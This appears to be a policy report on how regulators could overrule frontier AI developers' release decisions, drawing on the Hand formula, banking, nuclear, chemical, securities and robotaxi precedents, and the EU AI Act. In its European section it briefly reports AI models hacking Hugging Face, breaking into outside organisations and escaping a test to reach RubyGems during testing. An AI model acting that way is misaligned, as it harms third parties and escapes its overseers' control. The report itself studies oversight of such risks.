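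The word "imminent" may be a weaker requirement than it seems. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present or impending, even if the disaster itself is far off. A Secretary could argue that any model with a material risk qualifies on the day of its release. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add a further requirement.

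### The Hand formula and its weak point

All of these wordings leave open how much precaution is enough. The best-known answer in American law also comes from Learned Hand. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand had to decide whether her owner should have kept someone aboard, and in 1947 he put the question as algebra:

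B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the loss if it happens. The owner has a duty to take the precaution when B is less than P times L. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the accident.

Suppose another month of work on a model's safeguards would cost $100 million, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $100 billion. The developer should do the work if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in a thousand.

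A company can estimate B from its accounts, although a fair figure would include what the public loses by waiting for a useful model. L is harder to estimate, but the statutory threshold of $1 billion in damage gives a sense of scale. P is the hardest. Hand could draw on long experience of barges in a crowded harbour, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier models. Tests can measure how often safeguards fail against the testers, but not how many dangerous people will try the model, how skilled they are, or whether they could carry out the rest of an attack. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons, but not exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. The developer also runs most of the tests itself and benefits from a low estimate of P.

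Small disagreements about P can therefore decide the case. If the month of work lowers the chance of disaster by one in a hundred, it is worth $1 billion and the developer is plainly obliged to do it. If it lowers the chance by only one in ten thousand, it is worth $10 million, a tenth of its cost.

The formula still helps to distinguish the two kinds of reviewer. A reviewer who substitutes its own judgement uses its own best estimate of P, while a deferential reviewer uses the lowest estimate that a careful person could defend and intervenes only if the precaution is worth its cost at that estimate. In the example, the deferential reviewer would intervene over any precaution costing less than $10 million. The clearest cases of unreasonableness will therefore involve cheap precautions that a developer skipped, rather than expensive ones that it weighed and rejected.

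The July text of the FRONTIER Act instead counts a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with an obvious gap in its safeguards. For example, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and $10 billion in expected catastrophic losses would pass even if its developer had skipped a $100 million precaution that would halve those losses. Hand's formula would require that precaution.

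### How strict should a reviewer be?

A reviewer will sometimes block a sound decision or let a bad one through. As an invented example, suppose developers make 100 risk decisions, of which 2 are bad. On average, a strict reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones but also blocks 10% of the sound ones, while a deferential reviewer catches 60% of the bad ones and blocks 1% of the sound ones.

| | Strict reviewer | Deferential reviewer |
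|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions blocked, out of 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Sound decisions blocked, out of 98 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| All blocks | 11.4 | 2.18 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 14% | 55% |

Six out of seven decisions that the strict reviewer blocks are sound, even though it allows 90% of sound decisions. Sound decisions are so much more common than bad ones that the 10% it wrongly blocks make up most of its blocks.

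Strict review may be justified even with a poor hit rate, because a missed disaster may do far more harm than a needless delay. The strict reviewer catches 0.4 more bad decisions than the deferential one but wrongly blocks 8.82 more sound ones. Strict review is therefore better only if missing a bad decision does more than about 22 times as much harm as blocking a sound one (8.82 / 0.4 ≈ 22).

Whether it does again depends on P. A bad decision creates an indefensible danger, but most of the time the disaster may still not happen. If a wrongful block costs $100 million, a missed bad decision must cost more than about $2.2 billion on average to justify the strict reviewer. A bad release with a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $5 billion, so the strict reviewer does better. At a 1% chance, the expected cost is $1 billion, and the deferential reviewer does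 better.

The share of bad decisions matters just as much. The break-even figure would fall from 22 to about 4 if 10 in 100 decisions were bad, and rise to about 90 if only 1 in 200 were. Someone who thinks competition has made developers careless should therefore want a strict reviewer, rather than the deferential one that would suit developers who are usually careful.

Having some reviewer is much easier to justify. On the same figures, the deferential reviewer prevents 1.2 bad decisions for every 0.98 sound ones it blocks. Leaving aside the cost of running the review, that is better than no reviewer as long as a missed bad decision does at least about four-fifths as much harm as a wrongful block. Catastrophic risks easily meet that condition. The assumption that a real reviewer could be this accurate is harder to defend.

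The right standard also depends on how long a block would last. A one-week suspension is much less burdensome than a ban, so an official could reasonably order one on weaker evidence, then defer more to the developer when deciding whether to extend it. Officials should be stricter from the start if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because they can't correct a missed mistake after publication.

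*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators start with broad principles under close oversight and add more rules as knowledge improves. Detailed rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The chapter assumes that regulators have limited expertise, but are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. "Clearly unreasonable" is a broad principle of this kind, so the argument is a reason to accept it, although its flexibility would leave developers somewhat unsure which decisions a government could overrule.

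### The 90% case again

The developer in the 90% case justified lowering its requirement from 99% by pointing to a rival's similar model. That change is larger than it sounds because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. With a 1% chance, as under the 99% requirement, the figure would be about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that bans suspicious accounts quickly may stop an attacker after two or three.

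A strict reviewer would probably block the release, reasoning that the old requirement was sensible and nothing about the model justified the change. A deferential reviewer would first need to know how well the rival's safeguards work, which the example leaves out. If they hold in only half of tests, attackers can already get the same help more easily from the rival, and the new model adds little to P. The release would be unattractive but defensible. If they hold in 99% of tests, the new model becomes the easier place to get that help, and the developer's only stated reason fails. Releasing the model anyway would be clearly unreasonable unless the developer had some other protection, such as very fast monitoring.

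The cost of the alternative also matters. If the developer could have restored the 99% level with a few weeks of inexpensive work, it would have to explain why it didn't wait. It could not justify the decision just by pointing out that a rival was already selling a similar product.

The bills would treat the case differently. Under SB 1047, a court judging reasonable care could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of similar companies, so a rival's weak protocol would have helped the defence. Under the original RAISE ban, the attorney general would have had to show that catastrophic misuse was a probable consequence, which would have been difficult at either 90% or 99%. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", so the developer might argue that its rival had already made the help public. The bill's separate exclusion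 for public information weakens that argument because, as in SB 53, it does not count a rival's model as a public source.

### When no agreed test exists

A deferential standard is easiest to apply when everyone accepts how the risk was measured. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the model's long-range autonomy, which OpenAI said it had no definitive test for. If a decision is unreasonable only when it conflicts with accepted evidence, a developer could never lose a case about a danger nobody knows how to measure.

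The reviewer can avoid that result by examining how the developer dealt with its ignorance. A careful company would use several imperfect measures, bring in outsiders, and start with a limited, reversible release. Developers can meet this demand, as OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out. A developer that reasons "there is no test, so there is no danger" has ignored an important part of the problem, much as the American agency ignored airbags. Its decision would be clearly unreasonable even if the model later proved harmless. A developer that tried the available measures and released the model cautiously would normally pass, even if a different measure might have given a worse result.

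### When experts split

Suppose the tests are good but independent experts disagree about what they mean. Half think another month of work would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a hundred, and half think by one in ten thousand. The average is about one in two hundred, which makes the month's work worth roughly $500 million. A strict reviewer who gave both camps equal weight would order the developer to spend the $100 million on that work, but a deferential reviewer would allow the release because half of the experts could defend it. Deference can therefore mean forgoing precautions that are worth more than they cost, and the expected loss is highest when the possible disaster is largest.

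English medical law has faced the same problem. Since a 1957 case about electroconvulsive therapy, a doctor has generally not been negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the treatment, even if others would not. In 1997 the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis. A reviewer of AI decisions could apply both parts by checking that the experts who considered the risk acceptable did not all work for the developer, and that they had an answer to the opposing evidence.

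If they pass those checks, the release is not clearly unreasonable, even if the other half are very worried. A legislature that wants protection against disputed dangers would have to choose a lower trigger, such as "serious risk", and accept more wrongful blocks. But a deferential reviewer could still insist on cheap precautions. Even on the optimists' estimate, lowering the risk by that amount is worth $10 million. If a trial with a few hundred vetted customers offered the same protection for $5 million, neither group of experts would support a developer that refused the trial and published the weights.

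## What happened in other industries when regulators could intervene?

Officials in several other industries can already overrule a company's risk decision, and some work under tests similar to those proposed for AI. Their experience suggests that they need more than legal power to stop a bad decision in time.

### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank regulators can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Congress never defined the phrase. Some courts relied on a description that John Horne, a federal savings regulator, gave Congress in 1966. He described it as conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could lead to abnormal risk or loss if it continued. This test is broad because a regulator doesn't have to show that a loss is probable. Regulators can also fine a bank, end its deposit insurance, or issue a temporary order while a case is pending.

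Most supervision happens without an order. Examiners read a bank's internal documents, meet its managers and issue findings, which are formal notices that the bank must fix something. Silicon Valley Bank and its parent company had 31 open findings when the bank failed on 10 March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve, which supervised both. The bank had put depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Two days after the failure, the government guaranteed all the deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

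Examiners had seen much of the weakness at Silicon Valley Bank. In November 2021 they issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. In May 2022 they faulted its board, internal audit and risk management. In August 2022 they told the bank that they intended to take enforcement action, as JD Supra recounts. They planned a mild action, a non-public agreement called a memorandum of understanding. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, from bankregblog, quotes the Fed's own review as saying that staff worked on the memorandum for more than seven months and that the bank failed before they delivered it.

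Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. No written policy required this. In 2021 they had told the bank to expect an agreement about its information technology, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* adds that staff named the bank in a briefing to the Fed's governors on 14 February 2023, less than four weeks before the failure. In the briefing, staff warned of "significant safety and soundness risks" at banks with large unrealised losses. As next steps, they proposed staff training and raising awareness in the industry.

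The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and had not done enough to get the ones they found fixed. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that supervisors were "plenty assertive", but about compliance processes rather than the risks that sank the bank. The supervisors' findings give this some support. By my count, only seven of the 31 were about liquidity or interest rates, and many of the others were about matters such as passwords, data and vendors. The interest rate finding dates from November 2022, but the six liquidity findings were sixteen months old when the bank failed, so a wrong focus can't be the whole explanation.

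Two other bank regulators have since narrowed the test: the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an imprudent practice counts as unsafe or unsound only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, or if continuing it is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The agencies finalised the rule in August 2026, effective 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

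The two agencies cite Silicon Valley Bank as a reason for the change, since they want examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks. Opponents told them the change would stop examiners from acting early. I think the opponents have a point about cases like this one. A badly designed stress test does no harm until depositors start to leave, so in 2021 an examiner might have struggled to show that harm was likely. A similar requirement to show likely harm would suit frontier AI even less, because the disasters that matter most are improbable in any given year.

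### The Davis-Besse reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and keeps inspectors on site. It can order a plant to shut down if the plant breaks its licence conditions and poses an undue risk to the public. In 2001 operators at several plants found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The water in the vessel contains boric acid, which can eat through the steel if it leaks. That August the NRC asked vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of the following March.

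The evidence against waiting was indirect but strong. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking tubes. In three of them, cracks ran around the tube, which could make the tube break off and let coolant escape. FirstEnergy had examined 65 of its 69 tubes in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Its licence allowed no leakage from this part of the reactor.

On 21 November, the NRC's executive director told the commissioners that staff intended to order a shutdown by the end of the year (Travers, 2001, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*). The draft order put the burden of proof on FirstEnergy, requiring the reactor to stay off until the company showed "reasonable assurance" that the tubes had no significant defects.

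The NRC never issued the order. The day after it told FirstEnergy that an order was coming, the company offered to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One official later called the measures "window dressing", and the operator turned out to have other duties.

On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy found that acid had eaten through six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a cavity the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant stayed shut for two years.

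*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, traced part of the problem to the standard of proof. NRC officials believed they could not enforce the licence's ban on leaks without direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the reactor down and inspecting it. GAO called this a Catch-22. The draft order avoided it by relying on a "potentially hazardous condition", but the agency had no guidance on how much evidence such an order needed.

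The NRC also relied on an estimate of the probability of harm, which is P in Hand's formula. It put the yearly chance of a broken tube causing a leak at 1 in 50, and the chance of such a leak damaging the core at about 1 in 370. Together, these give a yearly chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500, or roughly 1 in 137,000 over the seven weeks between the end of December and mid-February. That makes a shutdown order look excessive, but GAO's consultants thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was questionable. The yearly figure also exceeded the level of risk that the NRC normally accepted.

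The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had largely wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency disputed this, and GAO found no records that could settle the question. The chairman, replying for the NRC (2003), said staff had prepared the shutdown order in case they needed it, while staying open to new information from the company.

An order would have exposed the hole only about seven weeks sooner, and the threat of one brought the shutdown forward by six weeks. The longer delay came from failing to recognise the corrosion, which had probably been developing for several years. Inspectors on site had seen acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors but did not understand what they meant. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28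 million and accepted that employees had given the NRC false information about past inspections.

### Asbestos and "unreasonable risk"

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict or ban a chemical that presented "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". New York's legislature used almost the same words in its original ban on releasing dangerous AI models. Unlike that ban, the chemicals law also required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

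The agency began work on asbestos in 1979 and reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it banned most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits.

Manufacturers sued over the EPA's asbestos ban, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the rule back in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic, but objected that the EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation and had never calculated how many lives it could save with warning labels or stricter workplace controls. They wrote that the agency could not "skip several rungs" and had to show that each milder measure would fail before it chose a ban.

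The judges had some fair complaints. The EPA expected its ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, and it had declined to weigh the danger of substitutes known to cause cancer. In the airbag case, the Supreme Court also asked the regulator to consider the obvious alternatives. But the EPA had spent ten years on a substance with a long record of killing people. An AI regulator under the same statute would have to rule out every milder safeguard for a model that had existed for a few weeks and had not yet harmed anyone.

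The ban survived only for new uses and for products that manufacturers had already stopped making. Rothschild (2024) writes that the law was long considered to have no practical effect, and that after the ruling the EPA stopped using it to seek bans. The agency also had trouble getting evidence. Before it could make a company test a chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which is hard to do without tests.

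Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA now considers cost only when it chooses a remedy, not when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The reform also removed the "least burdensome" condition and allowed the agency to order tests directly. Companies can't put a new chemical on the market until the EPA has made a finding about its risk, whereas under the old law they could go ahead if the agency did nothing. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the United States, although it gave some users up to twelve years to stop. The new wording clearly mattered, but the ban still came almost eight years after the reform and 35 years after the first ban.

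### Apple's shares in Massachusetts

Securities law offers the clearest comparison between disclosure and a judgement on the merits, because the United States ran both systems at once. A company selling shares to the public had to satisfy the Securities and Exchange Commission and usually the states too. The SEC (1997) explains that it considers only whether a company has disclosed everything material, even if the investment is poor. About 40 states also judged whether the offering was fair to investors. Under this "merit review", a state might object to cheap shares for insiders or to a price above 25 times the company's yearly earnings.

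Apple Computer went public on 12 December 1980 at $22 a share. Cole (1980), in *An 'Orderly' Debut For Apple*, reported for The New York Times that Massachusetts had blocked the sale there as "too risky". A Texas official approved it but called it "a close call". Apple did not try to sell shares in Illinois because of the state's strict laws. The company had earned $11.7 million that year and had 54.2 million shares, so the offer price was about 100 times earnings per share. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute Massachusetts's refusal to the high price and describe the refusal as perhaps the most egregious example of merit review.

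Apple later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The R Street Institute's *If we had it to do over again* uses the case to warn regulators about the limits of their foresight. The title quotes an unnamed Massachusetts official, who told The Wall Street Journal that the state should have barred Genentech, a biotechnology company that had gone public two months before. Genentech also became a great success.

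The refusal seems less foolish given what investors knew in 1980. When Apple's shares went on sale, Genentech's had fallen 45% from their first-day close, from $71.25 to $39. By the summer of 1982, Apple's own shares had fallen to about half their offer price. Massachusetts was applying a rule against very high prices, not predicting that Apple would fail. Such a rule will exclude a few very successful companies along with many bad investments, so Apple's success alone can't show whether it did more harm than good.

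The stronger objection to merit review is that investors choose their own risks. A Massachusetts resident who bought Apple shares after reading the prospectus could lose only their own money. This objection does not apply to frontier AI, which endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

In 1996, Congress chose disclosure and ended state merit review for nationally traded shares. The federal system is still stricter than the state AI laws. A company needs independently audited accounts and can't sell shares in a registered offering until the SEC declares its registration effective, whereas no official has to clear the summary that a developer publishes under California's SB 53. If AI disclosure worked this way, officials could have delayed the release in the 90% case until the developer had properly explained its lower requirement, but they would then have had to allow it.

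### Cruise's robotaxis

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need. It can suspend a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public or if a company misrepresents safety information, and can do so immediately when public safety requires it. The department had already used a milder power that August, when Cruise agreed to its request to halve the company's fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

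Cruise met the DMV the day after the October crash. According to the department, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted playback, and that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging.

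The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide that week and recalled 950 cars to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

This was the quickest of the five interventions, partly because Cruise could not operate without the state's permission. The permit also gave the duty to be truthful much more force. Cruise lost its driverless service in California, whereas under SB 53 a developer that misleads the public can pay a fine and keep selling its model. However, the department still acted only after someone had been hurt.

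### Proof, access, speed and willingness

| | Who had to prove what | What officials could see | How quickly they acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Officials, under a broad test, though staff felt they needed extra evidence | Internal documents and managers | Enforcement unfinished after seven months | No order before the bank failed |
| Davis-Besse | Officials, who thought they needed direct proof of a leak | The plant, but not the hidden damage | About two weeks from draft order to compromise | Shutdown seven weeks later than staff wanted |
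| Asbestos | The EPA, which had to rule out every milder measure | Over a hundred studies, with limited power to order tests | Ten years | Court overturned most of the ban |
| Apple | The company, which had to satisfy the state | The offering documents | Before the sale | Sale blocked in Massachusetts |
| Cruise | The DMV to suspend; Cruise to get its permits back | Crash reports and video | 22 days | Immediate suspension |

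Five selected cases cannot show how often intervention works. Writers return to Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse because something went badly wrong, and to Apple because the company became so successful. Ordinary successful interventions are much harder to find. Bank supervision is normally confidential, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) describes its release of the Silicon Valley Bank files as exceptional. If an examiner persuades a bank to fix a liquidity problem in time, the public will probably never hear about it. The *Preface* also warns that it was written with the benefit of hindsight.

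The cases are better evidence of how intervention can fail than of how it can succeed. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners already had plenty of access to information, so more would have made little difference. A deadline for acting on serious findings might have helped more. This matters for proposals to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised, such as Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, because officials who see a problem may still spend months building a case.

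Officials also acted more readily when intervening caused the public little disruption. Massachusetts residents could invest in something else, and San Franciscans could take a human-driven taxi or one from Cruise's rival Waymo. Closing a bank or a power station is much more disruptive. An AI regulator would probably find it easier to delay an update like GPT-6.1 Astra than to suspend a model that thousands of businesses already used, so it would do better to intervene before a release.

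Frontier AI moves faster than all five industries. OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra within two months of releasing it. At that pace, several models would have been replaced in the seven months that the Federal Reserve's staff spent on one mild agreement, and no frontier model has lasted as long as the ten years the EPA took. Officials overseeing AI also have much less to compare a new model with. The NRC knew what had happened in six nearly identical reactors, and the EPA could count deaths from asbestos.

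An AI regulator could investigate a suspected danger more easily than the NRC could. The NRC couldn't look for cracks without shutting down the reactor, so it needed strong evidence to justify an inspection. Testers can examine an AI model while customers use it, or before its release. Officials with a right to run their own tests could therefore check a suspicion with little disruption to the developer, and would not need to prove the danger first. Those tests would still miss dangers that nobody yet knew how to measure, much as the inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the acid but did not know what it meant.

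## Which authorities outside the United States can overrule a developer?

Outside the United States, the European Union has the broadest power to overrule American developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a frontier model, test it, require stronger safeguards and make the developer withdraw it from the European market. By early December it had only sent questions. China requires companies to get official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. Britain has an expert testing institute, but companies don't have to give it access to their models.

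### The European duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls these systems "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, even one established outside the EU (scope clause, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

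Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents without undue delay, and to protect the model adequately against theft and intrusion. The Act defines systemic risk loosely, as large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets no minimum number of deaths.

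The EU AI Act differs from California's SB 53 because it requires developers to mitigate risks. A developer can therefore breach Article 55 even if it honestly discloses that its precautions are weak. The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, so someone has to judge that case by case.

### From an alert to a recall

That job falls to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The Act gives it a series of powers, each with its own trigger:

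| Article | Power | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A panel of independent experts sends the AI Office a formal alert | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance, or the panel makes a well-supported request |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk |
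| 93 | Request mitigation | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act, withheld information or access, gave misleading answers, or ignored a requested measure |

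The Office can act without waiting for an alert. It can bring in outside experts to run an evaluation, according to RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, and it can demand access even to source code. The low bar for testing matters most here, because the Office can test a model to find out whether its suspicion is right and so avoid the Catch-22 of Davis-Besse.

The word "request" in Article 93 is misleading, because a developer that refuses can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but the clause leaves out Article 55. The Commission therefore needs an evaluation before it can request better safeguards against a systemic risk. Oddly, it doesn't need one to request a recall, the harshest measure. A developer facing a recall without an evaluation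 would surely argue that it was neither necessary nor appropriate, and EU law's general proportionality requirement would help its case.

Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. They can also challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On complex technical questions, those courts usually intervene only over a manifest error, so they would defer to the Commission rather than to the developer.

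The fines can be much larger than the American ones. A developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover could owe $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the timetable for developers' duties or their enforcement and, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, did not roll back anything that already applied.

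The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

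The harder cases arose in the summer, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

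That would be about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The Commission did not have its powers for the first weeks of that period, and a new regulator has reason to be careful with its first case. It also has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Even so, a developer can replace its leading model in less than five months.

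### Can Brussels reach a model before its release?

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during testing. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of that phrase describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. Nobody at OpenAI intended to test the model on Hugging Face, so the exemption may still apply.

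The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 partly supports this reading because it mentions risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission has already applied this reading at least once, when it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May. In that incident, models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market.

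The Commission's argument is fairly strong for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, but weaker for one that it uses only internally. The Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that only helps its developer do AI research could therefore fall outside the law.

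The remedies also fit unreleased models badly, because an order to restrict sales has no effect on a model that isn't being sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might instead require a developer to cut a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem. That would be mitigation under Article 93, so the AI Office would first have to evaluate the model.

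### The Code of Practice

Most large developers show they comply with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Code's safety chapter requires a framework much like those described earlier. The developer chooses how to divide each systemic risk into tiers, usually by what the model can do, and chooses the criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also promises not to go ahead with a model that fails the criteria until it has reduced the risk.

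This freedom has limits. A signatory has to justify its criteria and build in a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model becomes more capable later, or users find a way around the safeguards. It must give the AI Office unredacted copies of its framework and any updates within five business days of adopting them. By the time it releases a model, it must normally also have given the Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

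The AI Office can question all of this. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a developer can meet its own criteria and still breach Article 55. But the Office has no published figure to compare with the developer's, and it would have to explain to a company that knows the model better why a particular margin was too thin. The Commission also endorsed the Code as an adequate way to comply, which makes it awkward to punish a signatory that followed it in good faith. The Office would probably find it easier to challenge a developer that gave poor reasons for its criteria than one that gave good reasons for lax criteria.

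### The 90% case in Brussels

Suppose the developer in the 90% case has signed the Code and releases its model in Europe. The AI Office gets the amended framework within five business days, whereas SB 53 allows 30 days for publication. The developer can release the model before anyone at the Office has read the framework.

The developer's reason for the change would look weak under the Code. A signatory can rely on a comparison with another model already known to be safe only if it knows in detail how that model works and what safeguards it has, and developers rarely know that much about a rival's product.

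Article 91 would let the Office ask for the test results, any internal objections, and an estimate of what it would have cost to get back to 99%. The Office could send similar questions to the rival if it also sells in Europe. The case depends on how well the rival's safeguards work, which neither the developer nor an American attorney general enforcing SB 53 can easily find out.

The Office could then test both models itself under Article 92 by trying to break their safeguards. If the rival's safeguards proved weaker, the Office should pursue the rival instead. If the rival's safeguards held in 99% of tests, and the new model gave real help with, say, a biological weapon, the Commission could plausibly claim a serious and substantiated concern and request that the developer restore its safeguards to the old level. If the developer refused, it could be fined.

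The EU can overrule this developer without showing that the decision was clearly unreasonable. It can require mitigation because of the danger the model poses, however carefully the developer reasoned. This is closer to a review on the merits than to the deferential test, although the word "substantiated" means that officials need evidence.

The developer could also try to settle. Under Article 93 it can offer commitments, perhaps a level of 97% and faster bans for suspicious accounts, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The result could be a quick improvement or a weak compromise like the one at Davis-Besse.

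The weakness in this process is that the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish any of these steps, and the model stays on sale while they go on.

### China approves first, Britain asks

China intervenes earlier. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the filing works as a licence, because officials review it and can reject it before launch. Regulators can also order a company to suspend its service later, and can have foreign services blocked.

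The Chinese system has numerical standards. Under a 2024 technical document for these assessments, the company should sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse. These thresholds apply regardless of how competitors' models perform.

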